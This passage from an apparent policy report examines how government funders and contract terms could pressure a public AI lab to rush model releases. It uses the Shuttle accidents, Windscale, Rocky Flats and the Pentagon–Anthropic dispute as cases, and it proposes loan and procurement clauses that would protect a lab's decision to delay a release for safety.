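The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in 2003 that this deadline had influenced many decisions in the months before the accident. Foam had also come off during a launch in October 2002, and a full investigation could have delayed the flights that followed. The board thought the deadline might have subtly affected how managers handled that incident and the damage to Columbia. It gave at least as much weight to NASA's culture, its weak safety organisation and years of tight budgets, and did not treat the schedule as the main cause.

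*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* connects the two accidents through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". People notice a fault, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to see the fault as normal. At NASA this happened first with the seals and then with the foam. It could happen at an AI lab if each new model narrowly failed the same safety test and no release led to an accident.

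In both Shuttle cases, the organisation that failed was a public agency without shareholders. It had promised its funders a level of service that it could not safely provide. A public lab that had oversold its models to win a contract would face the same temptation to put delivery ahead of safety. The comparison is imperfect, because neither customer bought the Shuttle's services the way a ministry would buy an AI model, and nobody's life depends on the exact minute a lab releases one.

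### Windscale and the hydrogen bomb

The two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, existed to make plutonium for British nuclear weapons. In the mid-1950s the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb and wanted to test it before an international ban on tests. The bomb's designers needed tritium, which the reactors had not been built to produce. To make it, staff loaded the reactors with cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy that burns easily. They later switched to cartridges with less protective casing because these produced more tritium.

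The reactors' graphite cores also stored up energy as they ran, and staff had to heat them from time to time to release it. Staff had begun to leave longer gaps between these releases. During a release in October 1957, operators heated the core a second time, and a fire started that burned for days. It spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. Later estimates of the number of cancers it caused range from roughly 100 to 240.

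William Penney led the official inquiry that October. He also ran the laboratory that designed Britain's bombs, which needed the tritium, so in a sense the customer was investigating its supplier. The inquiry mostly blamed the second heating, which it judged too early and too fast, along with poor instruments and unclear responsibilities. It put very little blame on military demand. The government published only a summary and kept the full report secret until 1988.

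In *Windscale 1957* (1992), the historian Lorna Arnold put far more weight on the demands of the weapons programme, which had overstretched the staff and left little time for research on the reactors. Her account is more persuasive about why Windscale was fragile than why it caught fire that day. The graphite would have stored energy whatever the reactors were making, and a better-equipped crew might have heated it safely.

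Rivalry between governments set Windscale's deadline, even though it had no investors and no competing supplier. A public AI lab whose main customer is a defence ministry would probably face the same pressure.

### How Rocky Flats earned its fees

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made plutonium parts for American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owned the plant, bought its output and supervised its safety, while Rockwell ran it under contract. Every six months the department scored Rockwell's performance and used the score to set part of the company's pay, known as an award fee.

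Rockwell received $26.8 million in award fees between 1986 and 1988 despite serious environmental and safety problems, according to GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats* (1989). The accompanying report of the same title puts this at about 84% of the maximum, so all its shortcomings together cost Rockwell only about $5 million over three years. The Department of Energy had given production more weight than safety and played down the safety problems, and its headquarters did not review the scores.

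The department also rated contractors generously at sites other than Rocky Flats. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) examined six of the department's sites and found that the department had rated five of the contractors very good or excellent overall.

GAO's inquiry put more blame on the customer than the others described here did, because the department had written the scoring system and assigned the scores. But GAO audited the fees and did not try to show that they had caused a particular leak or fire. The plant had major fires in 1957 and 1969, long before the period GAO studied. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine, which was less than the award fees it had received over the three years GAO studied.

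The theory of measurable and unmeasurable tasks explains only part of this. The department had information about safety at Rocky Flats and chose to give it little weight. A government that buys AI models could likewise pay for excellent safety tests and then reward the lab for something else. Better measurement would not be enough if the official who sets the fee mainly needs the product.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

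The best-documented case of a government pressuring an AI supplier concerns how the government may use a model, rather than how soon it gets one. The main facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into all the department's AI service contracts.

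Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It defended them partly on principle and partly on safety grounds, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough to control weapons by itself. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

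Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. A supply-chain risk label is normally for spying or sabotage risks. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used law instead.

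Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts disagreed.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | The label was unlawful | The label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reasons | The government was punishing criticism, gave Anthropic no fair hearing and misused the law | Weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility |

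The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in favour of the government three times since 2018.

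The Pentagon had a reasonable concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan properly if a company reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. The California court partly answered this concern by finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not directly see how the military was using Claude. The limits were only contractual, though they would still have bound a department that kept its contracts. The court also accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. The dispute was about what else the Pentagon could do to a supplier that refused.

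Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon's supply-risk label could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, several times the value of its agreement with the Pentagon. The court denied an early request to suspend the label and described this as a "relatively contained" risk to one company. Anthropic now argues, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the ruling leaves other American companies open to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, a smaller supplier might decide it can't afford months in court.

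This is evidence that a government buyer may resist a supplier's safety restrictions, but it doesn't show that governments make labs hurry. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to skip tests or release a model sooner. Anthropic is also a private company with many other customers, which is probably one reason it could refuse.

A public lab would find it harder than a private one to refuse its government's demands. The government could replace the director instead of blacklisting the lab, and the director could hardly sue the lab's owner for punishing the lab's opinions. A lab owned by several governments would be better protected, as long as no single government could dismiss its managers or supplied most of its income.

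### Public purchasing as an anchor for sovereign AI

Some supporters of a public or regional AI industry want governments to be much larger customers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building works, or 13.6% of the EU's output. By comparison, public budgets are to provide at most €10 billion for the gigafactories.

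Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others commit a fixed share of their purchasing in certain fields to AI from within the group. They would start with critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics, and open their tenders to each other's companies. Suppliers could borrow against the guaranteed income, much as Airbus benefited from early orders. Brookings thinks this would be easier than raising new money, because governments have already budgeted for the spending.

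Spending 1% of the EU's public purchasing on AI would come to €20 billion a year. Paying for Leicht's $500 billion project over four years would take about 5%, which is hard to imagine when the total also has to cover roads, medicines and school meals. Even 1% would mean buying less of something else, unless the AI replaced things that governments already pay for.

Legal and political obstacles remain. World trade rules limit how far governments may favour their own suppliers, with exceptions for security. The EU's draft Cloud and AI Development Act, from June 2026, would have public bodies consider more than price when they buy cloud and AI services. Brookings calls this a small step that may not change what public bodies buy.

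Brookings suggests that the group concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care about who controls the AI as well as how capable it is, rather than copy the leading American models. The group could also adapt existing open models where this is safe and cheap. Buyers in these sectors would have good reasons to insist on reliability, and a supplier could serve many of them with a model well behind the frontier.

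Some of the proposal's terms could still encourage haste. Brookings calls for "milestones tied to deployment" and warns that delay is especially dangerous because foreign systems will become harder to replace once established. A milestone for deploying a model in a hospital could reward careful testing if the hospital had to approve the model first. If the milestone were only a date, it would work more like the space station deadline.

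### Does a captive market reduce the pressure to keep up?

A lab with guaranteed customers loses less when a rival releases a better model. Suppose ministries have promised a lab €2 billion a year for five years, and its next model would save them another €1 billion a year. Because of the guarantee, the lab still receives €2 billion a year if it spends six extra months on tests, but the ministries miss out on €500 million in savings.

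The pressure may come back, depending on what the customers can do about a delay. A group of schools might only be able to complain, but a defence minister could ask the prime minister to intervene. All of them would remember the delay when the five-year contract came up for renewal, so the lab would have less freedom as that date approached.

Leicht is sceptical of a protected market for a second-rate model. Companies forced to use one would have worse tools than their foreign competitors, which Leicht calls a recipe for disaster unless the project is ambitious enough to build something better. Reaching the frontier once would help for only "about three months" before the lab needed customers and a stronger product. On this view, protection increases the pressure to keep up, since the lab has to justify the protection to every company that would rather buy American.

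Leicht's argument applies best to companies that compete abroad and to armed forces that might face an enemy with better AI. It is weaker for public services. A tax office that uses AI to sort letters gains little from having the best model, and it can keep using last year's model while the lab tests the next one.

The Shuttle's customers had fewer alternatives. American policy had steered most government satellites onto it, so a delay could leave them on the ground. The air force had, however, won permission to buy some ordinary rockets as a backup. After the Challenger accident, the Shuttle did not fly again for more than two and a half years. Safety delays are therefore easier to accommodate in a captive market if customers have something else to use in the meantime.

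A ministry that has promised to buy from one lab also has less power to punish poor work, because it can't simply switch to another. The guarantee could give the lab time for safety tests but weaken one of its reasons to do them well. The effect would depend largely on whether the ministry could refuse a faulty model without breaking its promise.

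## Contract terms that protect a decision to delay

A lab can bargain with its funders for terms that make a safety delay cheaper. Other industries already use most of these terms, though rarely to protect a decision to delay for safety. The table lists six of them and shows how each would change the answers to the four questions: what triggers payment, what a delay costs, who judges safety, and what happens if a party fails to pay or deliver.

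| Term | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Reserve fund | The lab bears the cost of delay from savings, so it can go longer without missing a payment |
| Payment holiday | Lenders bear part of the cost of delay, and a missed payment leads to a new date instead of a default |
| Suspended deadline | A late delivery leads to a new date instead of a penalty |
| Availability payment | Having a service ready triggers payment, and the buyer bears most of the cost of delay |
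| Fee at risk | A safety failure costs the operator money even if it delivered on time |
| Independent approval | An outside judge decides whether the model is safe, and that decision triggers payment |

### Reserves and payment holidays

Lenders to privately financed roads and power stations often require the borrower to keep about six months of debt payments in a separate account. The account protects the lenders if revenue falls short, and it would also let a lab keep paying them while it tested a model that was not yet earning anything. Holding the money is fairly cheap. If a lab borrows an extra $500 million at 5% and earns 4% on it, the reserve costs $5 million a year.

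Keeping the money in the reserve is harder. A director who is short of chips will see $500 million sitting unused, and so will a finance minister looking for savings, so the loan contract would have to stop both of them from spending it on anything but a pause. A lab without a reserve may have the right to pause but be unable to afford it. Forethought's draft treaty for an international project, for example, sets aside no money for a pause.

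A payment holiday lets a borrower postpone payments. Grenada has this right under bonds it renegotiated in 2015. If a hurricane does enough damage, the government can postpone up to a year of payments, with interest on the amount it postpones. A Caribbean insurance fund estimates the damage with a computer model, so neither Grenada nor its creditors can argue much about whether the clause applies. After Hurricane Beryl in July 2024, Grenada postponed about $12.5 million without defaulting.

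This shows that investors can accept such a clause, although Grenada's creditors were in a weak position to refuse because the country had already defaulted once. A safety delay is also harder to cover than a hurricane because the lab decides when to delay. A lab that had run out of customers could claim a safety problem to postpone a payment. Lenders would therefore want someone outside the lab to confirm the problem, but nobody can yet estimate the danger of an AI model as well as insurers can estimate storm damage.

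### Stopping the clock on a deadline

Large contracts usually excuse some delays. American federal contracts generally do so only when the cause, such as a flood or a strike, was outside the supplier's control and not its fault. A danger that a lab finds in its own model might not qualify, because the lab built the model. A public lab would need a special clause to excuse a delay for that reason.

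The British Treasury's standard contracts for privately financed projects offer two ways to handle a delay. After a "relief event", such as a fire, the contractor gets more time but no money. After a "compensation event", such as the government's failure to hand over a site, it can get both time and money. The choice would matter a great deal to the lab in the earlier example, which had a $600 million government order with a June deadline. The table shows what six more months of testing would cost the lab.

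| What the contract provides during a safety delay | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|
| The deadline stands | $780 million |
| The deadline moves | $195 million |
| The deadline moves and the buyer pays the running costs | $15 million |

Moving the deadline removes most of the cost without the buyer paying anything extra. The last $15 million is interest on the late payment.

Buyers still have reasons to resist. A tax office that has let staff go because it expected a new model can't easily wait another six months. A ministry also can't tell whether a lab is late because it found a danger or because its training run went badly, and any lab would rather say it was being cautious than admit a mistake. A fixed limit on the suspension would help the ministry plan, but a lab that hadn't finished its tests by then would again be under pressure to deliver the model.

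### Paying for a service to be ready

An availability payment depends on whether a service is open and up to standard, not on how much people use it. For a lab, the service could be secure computing, a team of engineers and a working model, which need not be its newest. Tan and colleagues would require a public AI utility to offer everyone affordable access to its models, and the utility could meet that duty with last year's model while it tested this year's. They also suggest rewarding a utility that runs its models more cheaply than its peers do. That would need care, because monitoring for misuse costs money and a utility could look efficient by doing less of it.

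Britain pays for some antibiotics on a similar principle. Doctors try to keep new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them. A company paid per dose therefore sells little and has a reason to encourage more use. In July 2022 England's health service began paying Pfizer and Shionogi up to £10 million a year each, for one antibiotic each, regardless of how much doctors used. The contracts last up to ten years.

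A lab on these terms could restrict a risky model to a few vetted users without losing income. The terms would give less protection to a lab that delays a model's first release. Pfizer and Shionogi had won approval for their drugs before the payments began, and a company still developing an antibiotic gets nothing from the scheme until it has one to supply. If its contract had a fixed end date, each six-month delay would cost it £5 million. Two contracts are too few to show whether subscriptions affect how carefully companies test their drugs.

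Someone has to check that the service is up to standard. Emergent's vaccine factory kept earning its monthly fee despite failing inspections, and a council in Edinburgh paid for unsafe schools for years because nobody had checked them properly.

### The Edinburgh schools inquiry

In January 2016 a storm brought down about nine tonnes of masonry from an outside wall at Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh, when no children were there. A private partnership had financed and built the school about a decade earlier, and the council paid it a regular charge. After the collapse, engineers found defects in other schools by the same partnership, and the council closed 17 schools in all.

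An independent inquiry led by the architect John Cole reported in 2017 that bricklayers had not set the wall ties, which are metal pieces that hold a wall's two layers together, deeply enough. Their supervisors had missed the mistake, and nobody could see the ties once the walls were up. Cole did not think private finance itself had caused the defects. But the way the council and the partnership had used it increased the risk, because the council relied on the builders to check their own work and arranged too little inspection of its own.

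The payments depended on an independent certifier confirming that the schools were ready for use, but the certifier's job did not include closely inspecting the brickwork during construction. After that, the council could deduct money if a classroom was out of use or below standard, but a badly fixed wall tie is much harder to notice than a cold classroom. The council could stop paying for a school once it had closed, but by then it had been paying for unsafe buildings for about ten years.

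Independent approval is still probably the most valuable of the six terms, and Pfizer's Warp Speed contract shows that a supplier will accept it. The Edinburgh case shows that the approver's duties matter as much as its independence. A panel that received only a finished model and the lab's own test results would be in much the same position as the certifier. It would do better if it could run its own tests during training. It would also need enough staff to finish reviews promptly. If every review took eight months, the delays would hurt the lab and give ministers a good excuse to abolish the panel.

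### Paying road operators for fewer accidents

A government can pay for safe results instead of for approval. In Spain, for example, some toll motorway contracts since 2002 have let the operator keep the road for up to four extra years if it does well on several measures, including queues, road surface and accidents. The government compares each road's accident record with those of similar roads.

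Rangel and Vassallo's *Analysis of Safety-Based Incentives in Public Private Partnerships. The Case of Spain* used police records of accidents from 2007 to 2009 and data on 3,913 stretches of motorway, averaging 9 kilometres in length. After allowing for traffic, the number of lanes and the type of road, its model gave roads with a safety incentive about 27% fewer expected accidents (a factor of e^(−0.321)). The estimate is very imprecise, as the data fit any reduction from 2% to 47%.

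Even that range is probably too narrow. The stretches add up to about 35,000 kilometres in a network of about 13,500, so Rangel and Vassallo must have counted most of them once for each year. A dangerous bend raises the accident count every year, so three years of data on it are not three independent pieces of evidence. The roads with incentives were also probably newer, since no contract before 2002 included an incentive, and the model does not account for a road's age. Design clearly matters, because the older free motorways had about 26% more accidents than the newer ones.

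Related studies disagree about whether the incentives are linked to fewer deaths. *Do Public Private Partnerships improve road safety?* (Rangel, Vassallo and colleagues, 2010) linked them to fewer deaths, injuries and accidents. *The influence of economic incentives linked to road safety indicators on accidents* (Rangel, Vassallo and Herraiz, 2013) also found fewer accidents and injuries on toll roads with incentives. But that study found no fall in deaths, according to Albalate and Bel-Piñana in *The effects of Public Private Partnerships on road safety outcomes*.

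Albalate and Bel-Piñana compared private motorway operators with public ones, using records from 846 traffic-counting stations between 2008 and 2012, but did not test the incentive payments themselves. They found that the quality of a road's design mattered most. Among well-designed motorways, the private ones had between 34% and 70% fewer accidents with casualties, depending on the statistical method. Among older, poorly designed ones, private and public roads had about the same number of accidents, though the private roads had fewer casualties.

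Albalate and Bel-Piñana suggest that private management might have caused the difference, because safe roads attract paying drivers, operators can be liable for accidents, and some contracts reward safety, but they don't claim that it did. They also think that private operators have little reason to cut corners on roads, because a contract can specify a road's quality and an inspector can easily measure it. This reliance on measurable quality is the main reason to be careful about applying the result to AI.

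Tolls can also move accidents to other roads. Albalate had earlier found that Spanish roads beside toll motorways had more accidents than roads beside free ones. In Britain, Broughton and Gower estimated in 1998 that if tolls drove a tenth of the traffic off Kent's motorways, accidents across the county would rise by about 3.5%. An operator could earn a safety bonus while accidents rose on nearby roads. Similarly, a lab paid a bonus for having few incidents could turn away its riskiest users, who might then go to a less careful developer.

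Serious AI accidents would also be too rare for such a bonus to work well. Suppose a government promises a lab $100 million if its new AI model causes no serious accident. In the delay model, cutting the risk of such an accident from 10% to 2% takes 9.7 months of testing. That would raise the lab's chance of getting the bonus from 90% to 98%, which would increase the expected bonus by only $8 million. A bonus might do more to reduce everyday faults, which are common enough to count, but it would also give the lab a reason to keep quiet about them.

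### Lost fees and higher interest

The US Energy Department adopted stricter rules after it paid Rockwell most of its possible fees at Rocky Flats despite serious safety problems. Its standard terms for the companies that run its sites let it cut a company's fee by up to 10% for the least serious safety failures and by 26% to 100% for the worst. Officials can consider whether the company reported the problem itself, which should discourage hiding it.

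The department used this power after a drum of nuclear waste burst at an underground storage site in New Mexico in February 2014. Staff at the Los Alamos laboratory had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The company that ran Los Alamos received about $6 million for that year, out of a possible $63 million. The site took in no waste for almost three years, and the recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even this penalty was small compared with the damage, but it shows that a government can punish a contractor it depends on.

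A bond can carry a penalty too. With a sustainability-linked bond, the borrower typically pays about 0.25 percentage points more interest if it misses an environmental target. The Italian energy company Enel, which sold an early bond of this kind in 2019, missed a 2023 carbon emissions target and had to pay more interest on several later bonds. A lab could sell a similar bond with a safety target, such as a limit on how often outside testers get past its filters.

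The weakness is that the borrower usually proposes the target. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) describes how companies can also shrink the penalty by choosing a late target date or keeping the right to repay early. If the target date on a ten-year bond falls after nine years, the company risks only one year of higher interest. *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) found that investors accepted lower interest on these bonds, which often saved companies more than they would lose by missing the target.

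A lab would be tempted to choose tests that its models already passed. The usual penalty, $25 million a year on $10 billion, would also be too small to matter much, since the less patient lab in the delay model loses $100 million for each month it waits. A much larger penalty could leave a lab that missed its target with less money for safety work just when it needed more.

### A $10 billion loan with a safety-delay clause

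None of these terms would be enough alone, but several could work together in one loan. Suppose a public lab borrows $10 billion at 5% for four years, so that it owes the $2.82 billion a year calculated earlier. It spends $9.5 billion on chips and puts $0.5 billion in reserve. Its staff and electricity cost $100 million a month. The loan contract might include the following terms, in outline:

| Subject | Term |
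|---|---|
| Who may start a delay | The lab's head of safety, an independent panel or the national regulator; neither the lab's board nor the finance ministry can overrule them |
| Grounds | A specific danger, which they must describe in writing |
| Length | Up to six months at a time, and twelve months over the life of the loan |
| Payments to lenders | The lab pays interest from the reserve; repayments of principal stop, and the later ones move back by the length of the delay |
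| Running costs | The member governments pay up to $100 million a month |
| Confirmation | The delay starts at once, and the panel has 30 days to confirm or end it |
| Limits on the lab | It may not sell access to the delayed model or train a more capable one |
| False use | If the panel finds that the lab invented a danger to avoid a payment, the lab owes the postponed principal immediately and its managers lose their bonuses |
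| Honest mistakes | Repayments restart without a penalty |
| Default | Lenders may take the chips but not the models |

Without the clause, the lab would owe its lenders $235 million a month on top of its running costs, and its reserve would last about six weeks. With it, the lab would need to cover only the interest, at most $42 million a month, and the reserve would last a year. The lab's purchase contracts would need a matching clause, because a buyer's deadline could otherwise force the release.

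Letting the delay start before the panel confirms it leaves some room for abuse, but an urgent danger can't wait 30 days. A lab that was merely short of money would gain a month at most, and meanwhile it would earn nothing from the model. Without the ban on training a more capable model, a lab could use taxpayers' money and its lenders' patience to catch up with a rival.

Some of these protections could also discourage honest use. A head of safety who fears an accusation of fraud may say nothing, so the contract must clearly distinguish a lie from a mistake. Colleagues could also pressure the head of safety if a delay threatened their jobs, which is one reason to let the panel and the regulator start a delay too.

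The clause would expire after twelve months. If the panel still thought the model was dangerous, the lab would have to resume repayments without releasing it. The governments could then either pay the lenders or let them take the chips. Both options would be expensive, but neither would require the lab to release the model.

### Why lenders would charge for the clause

The lenders would still receive their interest on time. They would mainly worry that the chips lose value while the loan stays the same size. Suppose the lab delays a model for six months at the end of the first year, and the chips lose their value evenly over four years.

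| | Before the delay | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Loan still outstanding | $7.68 billion | $7.68 billion |
| Value of the chips | $7.13 billion | $5.94 billion |
| Money left in reserve | $0.50 billion | $0.31 billion |
| Lenders' loss if the lab defaults | $0.05 billion | $1.43 billion |

The delay adds $1.38 billion to what the lenders could lose. If the lab has a 30% chance of using the clause this way, and a 10% chance of then defaulting, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × $1.38 billion, or about $41 million. The lenders could cover this by charging about 0.16 percentage points more interest over the four years. They would probably ask for more, because they can't check either probability, and the labs that most want the clause may be the most likely to need it.

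A state guarantee would nearly eliminate this charge by moving the risk to taxpayers. They would take on an expected loss of $41 million, and would lose $1.43 billion if the lab defaulted after the delay. They would also pay up to $1.2 billion in running costs if the lab used all twelve months. Since the early 1990s, American law has required federal agencies to include the expected cost of a loan guarantee in the budget when they grant it. A government without such a rule could leave that cost out of its budget, making the clause appear to cost nothing.

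The guarantee might still be worth the money. In the delay model, making the less patient lab wait until its risk fell to 2% spared other people $1.6 billion in expected harm, though that figure is invented, as are the ones here. But the guarantee would give the finance ministry a reason to want the delay to end, so the panel should not report to the ministry.

A government could also guarantee only the repayments that the clause postpones, instead of the whole loan. For the delay in the table, these would be about $1.2 billion. The guarantee would cover most of the extra risk. Lenders could still lose money if the lab was badly run, so they would have a reason to check its accounts before lending.
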